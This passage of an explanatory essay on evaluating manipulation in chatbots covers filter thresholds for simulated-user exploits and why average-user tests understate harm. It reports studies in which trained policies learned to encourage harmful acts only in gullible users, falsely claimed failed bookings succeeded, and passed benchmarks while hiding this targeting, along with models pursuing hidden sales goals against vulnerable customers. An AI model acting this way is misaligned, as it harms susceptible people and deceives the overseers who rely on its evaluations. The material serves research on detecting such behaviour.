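These rates are probably too favourable, because extreme users' real responses are likely to look less like the reference population, so a filter would discard more of them. The score's rates for unmodified simulations are much lower, at 10% and 17%. At those rates, the stricter setting keeps 10 real exploits and the more lenient one keeps 17, with the same 45 and 90 false alarms. If a miss costs 20, the totals are 1,845 and 1,750, about twice the cost of not filtering.

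### Training changes the base rate

The example assumed that one exploit in ten is real. Researchers can't get this figure from how often the simulator behaves oddly in random conversations, because training a policy against a simulator steers it towards the simulator's errors. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, the policy imitated only its best-rated conversations. A reply can get into that group because people would like it or because the simulator overrates it, so overrated replies are more common there than in the conversations as a whole. The next round of training then starts from a policy that already favours overrated replies.

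A made-up case shows how quickly the base rate of real exploits can fall during training. Suppose that before training, 80% of the harmful replies that win a high rating would also work on some real people. The rest depend on an artifact and score slightly higher, and each round of training multiplies their ratio to real exploits by 1.5. After ten rounds, the odds of a real exploit have fallen from 4:1 to about 4:58, and the base rate from 80% to 6.5%.

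The effect could also be small. If ordinary flattery earns top ratings and works on real people too, training may not push the policy toward anything stranger. The size of the effect depends on the simulator, the policy and the length of training, so researchers have to estimate the base rate after training, from the exploits the policy found.

The estimate of how many exploits are real can change which setting is better. If only 20 of the 1,000 are real, moving from the stricter to the more lenient setting catches 1.8 more real exploits on average and adds 49 false alarms. The lenient setting is then worthwhile only if a miss is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 20, the stricter setting is the better choice.

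Elkan proves a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes. If a filter's probabilities are right for a base rate b and the true base rate is b′, then

new odds = old odds · [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose researchers developed a filter on equal numbers of real exploits and artifacts, and the filter gives a new case a 30% chance of being real. If only 10% of the exploits found after training are real, the corrected probability is about 4.5%, which puts the case just below the 1/21 cut-off (about 4.8%) instead of well above it.

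The correction assumes that only the proportions of real exploits and artifacts have changed, and that each kind still looks the way it did before. Training can break this assumption, since a policy trained on filtered conversations may learn to get past the filter. The old likelihood ratios will then overstate the evidence that an artifact is a real exploit, and researchers need to measure them again on the new cases.

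They can estimate the base rate by drawing a random sample of unfiltered exploits and checking each one carefully. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 5 of 50 are real, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With a cost ratio of 20, the likelihood ratio needed to keep a case could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5.

### Nobody has measured the cost ratio

The figure of twenty is a value judgement, and no study has established how much worse one kind of harm is than the other. Doctors have struggled for decades with the same problem when deciding how probable a disease must be before they treat it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine that threshold, despite several attempts. The threshold also varies with how much weight individual clinicians and informed patients give to the risks and benefits.

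Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the researcher never uses the formula. Anyone who discards cases below a probability t treats a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher who keeps only exploits that are more likely real than not treats the two errors as equally bad, while one who uses a cut-off of 20% treats a miss as four times as bad. Stating the ratio at least lets other people disagree with it, including people who speak for the users.

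The ratio often doesn't need to be precise. Choosing between the two settings in the example only requires knowing whether a miss is worse than five false alarms. Someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 30 can agree on the lenient setting.

The ratio also doesn't have to be the same for every case. Elkan points out that a bank loses the whole sum when it approves a fraudulent card payment, so its costs depend on the size of the transaction. In a testbed, a missed exploit that persuades Martin to bet his wages does more harm than one that makes him slightly overestimate his football knowledge, so the first should have a lower cut-off.

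### Very high ratios and tired reviewers

If a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm, the rule is to keep every case. In the example, an unfiltered list is already better than the lenient setting once a miss is more than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. With the weaker rates for simulated users, the figure is about 10. Someone who believes that no number of false alarms could outweigh any harm to a vulnerable person will never discard a case.

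One reply is that the cost of a miss is the full harm the exploit could do, multiplied by the chance that the exploit appears after release and nobody catches it some other way. This usually makes the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm large but finite. If a reasonable ratio still favours keeping every case, the score is too weak to justify discarding any. It can still be used to order the cases, so that reviewers start with those most likely to be real and most harmful.

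A more practical objection is that the formula counts every false alarm equally, however many there are, but reviewers who have dismissed dozens of absurd cases in a row may read the next one less carefully. Reviewers get 113 cases at the stricter setting (60% real), 167 at the more lenient one (46% real), and 1,000 with no filter (10% real).

Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the real exploits on the shortest list but only 80% on the middle one. They then find about 65 real exploits with the stricter setting and only 62 with the more lenient one, even though the lenient list contains more. In this example, the lenient setting finds fewer real exploits whenever the reviewers' success rate drops by more than about 12% of its value. The 95% and 80% are invented, and a team would have to measure its own rates, for instance by slipping known real exploits into the list.

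Grouping similar cases reduces the review load. A trained policy tends to repeat what works, so 900 artifacts may be a few dozen distinct tricks, and a reviewer can dismiss each trick once. With grouping, a real exploit that appears in five conversations is missed only if the filter rejects all five, but a filter that rejects one susceptible user's response as implausible will probably reject the other four for the same reason.

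### Capping the miss rate instead

The Neyman-Pearson approach avoids the cost ratio by fixing a maximum rate for the worse error and then making the other error as rare as possible. For example, a plausibility filter might be allowed to discard at most 5% of real exploits. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, describes the advantages over the cost rule, which requires known costs and doesn't guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level.

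The obvious method, choosing the threshold that discards 5% of a sample of known real exploits, often fails to keep the true error rate within the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this method on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The true error rate exceeded the cap in about half of them, because a sample is as likely to make the error look too small as too large.

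Their solution is to choose a more cautious threshold, using the ranked scores of known cases that played no part in building the score. The most cautious threshold such a set allows is the lowest score among the n known real exploits, so that the filter discards only cases that look less human than all of them. The true miss rate can exceed the cap α only if all n cases happened to score above the bottom fraction α of real exploits, which has probability (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability below δ, researchers need

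n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

A cap of 5% with a 5% risk of exceeding it requires 59 known real exploits. A cap of 1% at the same risk requires 299. With exactly 59, the threshold has to be the lowest score in the set, so one very odd person can make the filter keep almost everything. With 93, researchers can use the second-lowest score instead.

Fifty-nine confirmed exploits may be hard to find, and the guarantee covers only exploits like those in the set. If the set comes entirely from ordinary users, the filter could stay within the cap and still discard every exploit that works only on extremely susceptible people. Even with a representative set, the 5% that the filter may miss could be mostly those exploits.

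The cap also doesn't limit the number of false alarms. Tong and colleagues applied their method to records used to predict state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. They suggest that a 20% limit on missed onsets might be reasonable if political scientists are willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. That could mean about 2,500 false alarms to catch 48 of the 60 onsets. Some people would accept this for mass killings, but that is a judgement about the costs of the two errors.

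The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they respond to the base rate. When real exploits become rarer, a capped filter keeps the same threshold, so the number of false alarms per finding rises. The cost rule instead raises the threshold and misses a larger share of the real exploits. A cap suits a developer who has promised outsiders a certain level of protection, because the outsiders can check whether the filter meets it. The cost rule makes better use of a limited number of reviewers if the base rate estimate is roughly right.

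### Holding a case for a further test

Instead of keeping or discarding every case at once, the filter could also hold the uncertain ones. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds. Cases below the lower one go into one class, cases above the upper one go into the other, and cases in between stay undecided. This makes it possible to cap both error rates even when the two classes overlap a great deal. On data about reoffending, with a target of 25% for each error rate, a method that had to classify everyone met the target for one error but far exceeded it for the other. With indecisions allowed, both error rates were typically below 25%. The guarantee still holds when the base rate changes, under the same condition as Elkan's correction.

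Rava and Gang calculate error rates only over the cases that the method decides. Suppose a filter keeps 38 of 100 real exploits, discards 2 and holds 60. By this measure, its miss rate is 2 in 40, or 5%. But if nobody reviews the held cases, the filter has in effect missed 62 of the 100.

Whether a held case should be tested further depends on how burdensome the test is. Pauker and Kassirer analyzed the same choice for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is improbable enough, treat without testing when it is probable enough, and test only in between. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate the thresholds in a form that applies directly to exploits.

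Let the test confirm a share Se of real exploits (its sensitivity), reject a share Sp of artifacts (its specificity), and cost T. Without a test, a case below the cut-off would be discarded, so the test helps by rescuing real exploits. It is worth its price when

p · Se · C_miss − (1 − p) · (1 − Sp) · C_alarm > T.

The default above the cut-off is to keep the case, so there the test helps by removing artifacts, and the condition is

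(1 − p) · Sp · C_alarm − p · (1 − Se) · C_miss > T.

Suppose acting on a false alarm wastes 40 hours of work, a miss is twenty times as bad, and a test that takes 20 hours is right 90% of the time for both real and false exploits. The test is then worthwhile for exploits with a probability between 3.3% and 13.8% of being real. If the filter gives a 2% probability to Martin's thanks for a stake after eight months without a bet, researchers should discard the case without testing it. If it gives 30% to his rating of nine for the praise, they should keep that case without testing it. Even an exploit with a 50% chance of being real, where uncertainty is greatest, doesn't need the test, because misses are so much worse than false alarms that a far lower probability would be enough to keep it.

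A test is most valuable exactly at the cut-off, where it is worth

(Se + Sp − 1) · C_alarm · C_miss / (C_alarm + C_miss).

In the example, this comes to about 30 hours. The value can never exceed the cost of one false alarm, however bad a miss is, because researchers can always keep the case and risk the false alarm. A study with human participants is therefore hard to justify for a single exploit if a false alarm only takes up a colleague's afternoon. It is much easier to justify if the developer would otherwise retrain the chatbot or restrict what it may discuss.

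These thresholds are for a test that gives only a yes or no. Many tests give a graded result, which can be read more or less strictly depending on how probable the exploit was beforehand. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads to too little testing, so the range from 3.3% to 13.8% is probably too narrow for a graded test.

How researchers combine tests also matters. Suppose two filters each keep 68% of real exploits and pass 5% of artifacts, and their errors are independent. If a case has to pass both, only 46 of the 100 real exploits remain, along with 2 artifacts. If a case has to pass only one, 90 real exploits and 88 artifacts remain. This is better on both counts than the single lenient filter, which kept 77 real exploits and 90 artifacts. Requiring each case to pass several checks can therefore make the overall filter very strict,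 even if each check seems moderate.

Böttcher and Felder also assume that test results are independent, but note that they may be correlated in practice. Two plausibility filters trained on the same conversations would probably reject many of the same unusual users, so accepting cases that pass either filter would recover fewer real exploits than calculated.

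## Why judging by the average user understates harm

A given manipulation often works far better on some people than on others, and the most susceptible people may be the ones whose responses look least typical. Discarding unusual users can then exclude those who are easiest to manipulate, and a test that judges an exploit by its effect on the average user can miss nearly all of the harm.

### The average person's response is not the average response

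Suppose h(s) is the probability that a manipulation harms someone with susceptibility s. A test on an average user measures h(E[s]), the probability of harm at the population's average susceptibility, but researchers need E[h(s)], the average probability of harm across the population. The two are equal if h is a straight line, but manipulation often works only above some level of susceptibility, so the test can miss harm to more susceptible people. For example, if a chatbot praises a plan to bet a month's wages, most people will keep their money, whether they are slightly more or slightly less trusting than average, but someone far more trusting may place the bet.

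In the extreme case, h is 0 below a cut-off and 1 above it. If 2% of people are above the cut-off, the manipulation harms 2% of the population. The average person is below it, so the test finds no harm.

A less extreme example gives similar results. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are susceptible. A manipulation harms each susceptible user with a probability of 90% and each of the others with a probability of 0.1%. The expected number of people harmed is

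200 × 0.9 + 9,800 × 0.001 = 180 + 9.8 ≈ 190.

A test that includes only average users gives a harm rate of 0.1%, which predicts 10 victims among the 10,000 users. That rate is correct for average users, but the prediction understates the harm by a factor of 19.

Including the susceptible users when calculating the average hardly helps. Suppose researchers measure susceptibility as the log-odds of harm, ln(h / (1 − h)), a common scale in statistics. Ordinary users then score about −6.9 and susceptible users about 2.2. The population average is 0.98 × (−6.9) + 0.02 × 2.2, or about −6.7, which corresponds to a 0.12% probability of harm. A simulated user matching this average would lead researchers to expect 12 victims instead of 190.

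If a share g of users is susceptible, the manipulation harms a fraction H of them, and it harms a fraction b of everyone else, the true harm exceeds the average-user estimate by a factor of

[g · H + (1 − g) · b] / b.

The error is largest for exploits that hardly affect ordinary users. If the manipulation in the example harmed 5% of ordinary users instead of 0.1%, the true figure would be 670 people and the test would predict 500, a much smaller error. Judging by the average user can also overstate harm. If a manipulation works on 60% of people, the average person is probably above the cut-off, and the test would suggest that it works on everyone.

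### A policy that can tell users apart

If a policy had to treat everyone the same, ordinary users' ratings would protect the susceptible ones. Suppose every user gives a sober reply a 6, while encouragement to gamble earns a 9 from susceptible users and a 2 from the rest. Let q be the probability that the current user is susceptible. Encouragement has the higher expected rating when

9q + 2(1 − q) > 6,

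which means that q has to exceed 4/7, or about 57%. If 2% of users are susceptible and the policy knows nothing about them, encouragement earns 2.14 on average, so training on ratings favours the sober reply.

But conversations contain information about users, and a chatbot with a memory feature may have notes from earlier ones. The odds that a user is susceptible start at 1:49 and must reach 4:3 for the policy to encourage that user. By Bayes' rule, this takes one or more cues that together are about 65 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A note that the user follows the chatbot's suggestions without question might be enough. The policy can then encourage the susceptible users and respond soberly to everyone else, which gives an average rating of 6.06, the highest possible in this example.

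The average rating has risen by only 0.06, and 98% of users get the same replies as before. A test with average users may now find no harm because the policy no longer tries to manipulate them, even though it still harms the 180 susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are less exposed to this problem. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn exploits that work on annotators on average. Judging by the average therefore makes more sense for a model trained on annotators' ratings than for a chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings.

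### A filter can be right about almost everyone and wrong about a group

A plausibility filter can keep 97.5% of real people and still discard every susceptible user. Suppose a researcher takes the range that covers the middle 95% of people and treats anything above its upper end as implausible. This filter discards the strangest 2.5% of people, or 250 of the 10,000 users. If the 200 susceptible users are also the strangest, the filter discards all of them and only 50 of the other 9,800.

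If a filter wrongly discards a share e of all real people, its error rate within a group that makes up a share g of the population can be as high as e/g, or 100% if e is larger than g. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, researchers who know only the overall error rate would need it to be 0.2% or less to be sure that the filter discards at most 10% of the group.

The table shows four filters that each discard 250 of the 10,000 users. Researchers then estimate the harm from the users who remain.

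| Susceptible users discarded | Other users discarded | Predicted victims per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| **5 of 200** | 245 | 190 |
| **100 of 200** | 150 | 102 |
| **180 of 200** | 70 | 28 |
| **200 of 200** | 50 | 10 |

All four filters are equally accurate about real people overall, but the last one leads to the same estimate as a test that included no susceptible users.

Which row is realistic depends on how closely susceptibility and strangeness go together. They are hard to separate in a manipulation testbed, because the plausibility filter has to judge how users respond to manipulation. A susceptible user may otherwise write ordinary messages, but differs from other users in responding unusually to manipulation, for example by thanking a chatbot for harmful advice.

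Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found uneven errors in a different kind of classifier. They trained models to detect replies in which a company's chatbot uses something the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble, to push a product or option. With chatbots built on open-source models, the detectors missed 15.0% to 28.6% of such replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8.1% to 15.8% when the customer had said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a kind reply to an anxious customer also mentions the anxiety, so comforting and pressuring replies share most of their words.

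The detectors were also worse at recognising a vulnerability that was missing from their training data. Their AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering every vulnerability. These results show that an overall score can hide a higher error rate for vulnerable people, but not how many susceptible users a plausibility filter would discard, because the detectors assess the chatbot's reply rather than the user's plausibility.

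### The experiment with 2% gameable users

The best-known evidence that a policy can learn to target susceptible users comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues, released in 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, which they trained separately in four settings with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

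In the second setting, after therapy, users asked to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping their medication. In the fourth, users asked political questions that hinted at their own views.

The same Llama model usually played the user and gave the ratings. For conversations involving advice about risky actions, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead because they did not find Llama's simulation realistic enough.

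At first, every simulated user could be gamed. Besides encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy, the policy learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the risks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to one model.

A test with average users could have found some of these exploits. Users can't see a hidden booking error, so lying about it works on ordinary people as well as susceptible ones. But in therapy, Williams and colleagues expected many real users to prefer a difficult truth to approval of something they know is harmful, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population.

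The model that wrote the user profiles had instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users were independent. The model that gave the users' ratings also received different instructions for each group. The policy saw the profile as notes from earlier conversations, but no label showing how the user would rate.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both send the same message asking for help with his anger. The policy praises the independent Mateo's courage in admitting the problem and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert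 his dominance.

The training method may help explain why so few users were enough. A batch of 160 conversations contains about three with gameable users. If encouragement earns top marks in all three, those conversations make up 30% of the ten that the policy learns to imitate, although gameable users are only 2% of the population.

The 2024 version states that the training process will learn to target such a group. In the 2025 version, Williams and colleagues say only that it can, and add that the incentive depends partly on how easy these users are to identify.

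### How the policy recognised gameable users

A profile that calls someone gullible makes gameable users fairly easy to identify. Williams and colleagues tried other cues, and made half of the users gameable instead of 2%. When they removed the profiles but left clear differences in the opening messages, the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the differences were subtle, the policy struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but did so easily in two.

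In another variant, gameable and non-gameable users had identical openings, so the policy could only tell them apart by how they responded during the conversation. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with non-gameable users.

These rates would probably not hold in a population with 2% gameable users. If they did, among 10,000 people the policy would behave harmfully towards 150 of the 200 gameable users and 1,960 of the 9,800 others. With the invented ratings from earlier, its harmful replies would earn 2.5 on average, compared with 6 for a sober reply, so further training should make it more selective or more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the proportions to change with the share of gameable users. The variant shows that a policy can recognise susceptible users from conversation alone, but not that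 it would do so when they are rare.

In one variant, the profiles differed only in the favourite colour they implied, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned the connection, and it learned harmful behaviour faster than it had when the profiles described users as gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so that it tried fewer harmful replies.

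Real people's favourite colours presumably reveal nothing about how easily a chatbot can manipulate them. But the result suggests that a developer can't prevent targeting just by deleting sensitive traits from the chatbot's notes, because the policy can use any detail that correlates with high ratings.

In these variants, GPT-4o-mini, which graded the replies, didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had evidence that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that this capped the harm score at about 85%. A grader that judges replies as if the user were ordinary can therefore understate harm even when the test includes susceptible users.

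### Benchmarks barely registered the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on three public benchmarks, all scored so that higher is worse. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution becomes kinder or harsher when the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and counts how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

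| | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| **Therapy, all users gameable** | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| **Therapy, 2% gameable** | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Therapy, with safety data mixed in** | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the original model on every benchmark. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, which improved the scores further but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

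The benchmark prompts contain none of the cues the policy had learned to associate with gameable users, so nothing in them would make it behave differently from before. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, although here nobody planted the trigger on purpose.

Adding susceptible users in realistic proportions wouldn't solve the problem. The toxicity benchmark used 400 prompts. If 2% of them contained the right cue, the targeted behaviour could raise the score by at most 0.02, which is close to the benchmark's standard error of about 0.016. Researchers would have to report results for susceptible users separately to see the effect.

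Developers can look for targeting in conversations like those used for training, which contain the cues. Outside evaluators usually lack access to these conversations, so they may have to guess which users a policy has learned to target.

### The objection that gameable users are invented

A critic could object that Williams and colleagues found gullible users because they asked a language model to write some. They also instructed the model used for the ratings to respond differently for these users. On this view, the policy exploited fictional characters, and the experiment provides no evidence about people.

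Williams and colleagues agree that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, but they reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to give such feedback. They mention several reasons why someone might: people like replies that confirm their views, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and may not know what the chatbot has done. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a real example of a user who gave positive feedback after getting a model to break its safety rules.

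They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. That makes it harder to dismiss the simulated users as pure invention, though it doesn't prove that the feedback caused the chatbots' replies.

The reply successfully defends the claim that targeting is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the susceptible minority is or how often manipulation succeeds with its members, and the amount of harm depends on both. If 0.1% of users are susceptible and the manipulation harms 30% of them, about 13 in 10,000 users are harmed overall, so the average-user estimate of 10 is nearly right. If 5% are susceptible and the manipulation harms 90% of them, the number is about 460. Researchers can't learn from the simulation which case is closer to reality, because Williams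 and colleagues chose the share of gameable users and shaped those users' ratings through the prompt.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. The study found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks when models learned from annotators' feedback. This supports the general claim that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people. It is weaker evidence for targeting, because a model with no information about its annotators can't single out the most susceptible ones.

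### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users, but two later studies are relevant to parts of it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained models on interactions with simulated users, some of them biased. One model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, and to 33.5% when half were, so the effect grew much more slowly than the share of biased users. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, making only 5% of users biased lowered a model's score from 47.8 to 44.9. These figures support the claim that a minority's feedback can change a model, but they are averages, so they don't show whether the model treated biased users differently from the rest.

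Jiang and colleagues tested whether models adapt their manipulation to the person, but without training them on ratings. They gave 15 models 540 everyday two-option decisions and recorded which option each model recommended. Then they told each model, in instructions the customer couldn't see, to promote the other option. The customer's messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" in one message and that money was not an issue in the other.

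In one case, an airline customer had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 samples when it had no hidden goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller amount.

Jiang and colleagues measured targeting by calculating how much the hidden goal raised the rate of such exploitation among vulnerable customers, then subtracting the rise among customers who had said the opposite. For the nine open-source models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For the newest Gemini model, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these vulnerabilities. A test that included only calm customers with enough money would have understated how manipulative these models were.

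The models didn't exploit every apparent weakness. The open-source models used a customer's admission of knowing little about the subject less often than a customer's claim to be knowledgeable. Whether a customer had anybody to talk to made no clear difference. Researchers therefore can't assume they know which people a model will single out.

Two GPT models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers with money trouble than those without it, and GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Models can evidently avoid targeting, at least when the pressure comes from an instruction. These results don't show that the same models would pass the test by Williams and colleagues, because resisting an instruction is different from resisting many rounds of training that reward the behaviour.

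The customers were also synthetic, and Jiang and colleagues measured what the chatbots wrote, not how it affected people. For evidence of that effect, they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbot advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Developers training on those ratings would have seen little sign that something was wrong.

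### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved real users rather than simulated ones, but it shows how good average ratings can mislead a developer. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

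User ratings were only part of the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, since such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

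OpenAI's checks before release relied heavily on overall results. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The live trial compared versions by aggregate measures, such as ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch based on these favourable results despite its expert testers' doubts.

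The update is not an example of targeting, and OpenAI's account doesn't compare its effects on susceptible and ordinary users. But a policy that did target a minority would have looked even better in such a trial. Suppose it manipulates 2% of users, raising their approval rate from 50% to 90%, while everyone else gets the same replies as before. Overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and the developer sees a small improvement.

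In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could help with users who approve of a reply at first and regret it later. But if 200 of 10,000 users become deeply dissatisfied after a few months, average long-term satisfaction will still hardly change.

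## How many real users are highly susceptible

Williams and colleagues set the share of gameable users in their experiment at 2%, and nobody seems to have directly measured what share of real users a chatbot could easily manipulate. Companies, doctors and researchers have instead counted people in distress and people whom a chatbot appears to have harmed, which is not the same as counting susceptible users.

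The groups overlap, but they aren't the same. Someone in distress may distrust everything a chatbot writes, while a contented person with a good income may follow its every suggestion. A susceptible person also comes to no harm from manipulation if the chatbot never attempts it. For any given chatbot,

P(harm) = P(attempt) · P(success | attempt).

Researchers with a manipulation testbed want to know how likely an attempt at manipulation is to succeed, and how much that varies between people. If a chatbot tries to manipulate one user in 1,000 and succeeds half the time, it harms 0.05% of its users. But if the users it targeted were typical, a chatbot that tried the same thing on everyone would harm 50%. A low rate of harm today may therefore be due more to the chatbot rarely attempting manipulation than to users resisting it.

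### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from 27 October of that year, gives estimates for three signs of trouble.

| | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| **Possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% |

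The two columns are not always comparable. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported 800 million weekly users, which makes 0.07% about 560,000 people. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million by October 2026. At 900 million, 0.07% would be 630,000 people, and each of the 0.15% groups would be 1.35 million. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the groups would count them more than once.

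The share may have changed in a year, since OpenAI has replaced the models people were using. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates, and its later figures mostly describe the chatbot's replies. For example, Digital Trends reports that the newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

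A count of rare signs is also very sensitive to errors in detection. If π is the true share of users with a sign, Se the share of them that the system detects, and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake, then

reported share = π · Se + (1 − π) · f.

OpenAI's reported figure of 0.07% for users with signs of psychosis or mania could be too high or too low. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the cases, but it doesn't report how many users its system wrongly flags or how many cases it misses. If the system detects 90% of real cases but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, the true share is only about 0.02%. If it never flags anyone wrongly but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.14%.

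The weekly figure of 0.07% can also understate how many people show such signs over a longer period. If each episode lasted four weeks and nobody had more than one a year, 0.91% of users would have an episode during the year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.07%.

The 0.07% is a poor match for susceptibility because it leaves out people who are well but gullible and includes people whom a chatbot couldn't easily sway, so it neither supports nor refutes the 2% used by Williams and colleagues. If only 0.07% of their users had been gameable, about eight in nine of their 160-conversation batches would have contained no such users. Their experiment doesn't show whether the policy would still learn to target people that rare.

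Heavy use is an even less direct measure of susceptibility. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026. Fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without stopping. But some of these heavy users may be doing homework, and a teenager who spends five minutes a day on ChatGPT may believe everything in its replies. OpenAI also found that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes.

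### Vulnerability and harm in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, measures distress and harm separately. One language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

| | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| **User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis** | about 0.33% |
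| **Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion** | 0.076% |
| **Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs** | 0.048% |
| **Signs that the user had acted against their own values** | 0.018% |

The bottom two rows are the closest to a count of people harmed, and the study calls them a probable lower bound. A user who follows bad advice may never come back to say so, or may never recognise that it was bad. Grading errors could raise or lower all the figures. In a test, the screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The grading model was within one severity level of human judges in more than 95% of cases, but a one-level error could still mean rating moderate vulnerability as severe.

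The study also lets us roughly estimate how often people accept a distortion once the chatbot offers it. It analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Signs that the user had adopted such beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations sampled, or 720. If the 7,200 were all the conversations with that potential in the sample, the rate was about one in ten. This is closer to P(success | attempt) than any figure for distress is. But most of these users were seeking confirmation of something they already suspected, and the chatbot had no plan to manipulate them. The rate could be quite different for people who weren't seeking confirmation.

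Severe vulnerability was the most common of the four risk factors in the study. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the chatbot and treating it as an authority. The direction of cause is unclear, because a conversation that distorts someone's beliefs may also deepen their attachment. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI's figure for emotionally attached users (0.15%) may be more relevant to manipulation than its figure for users with possible psychosis or mania (0.07%).

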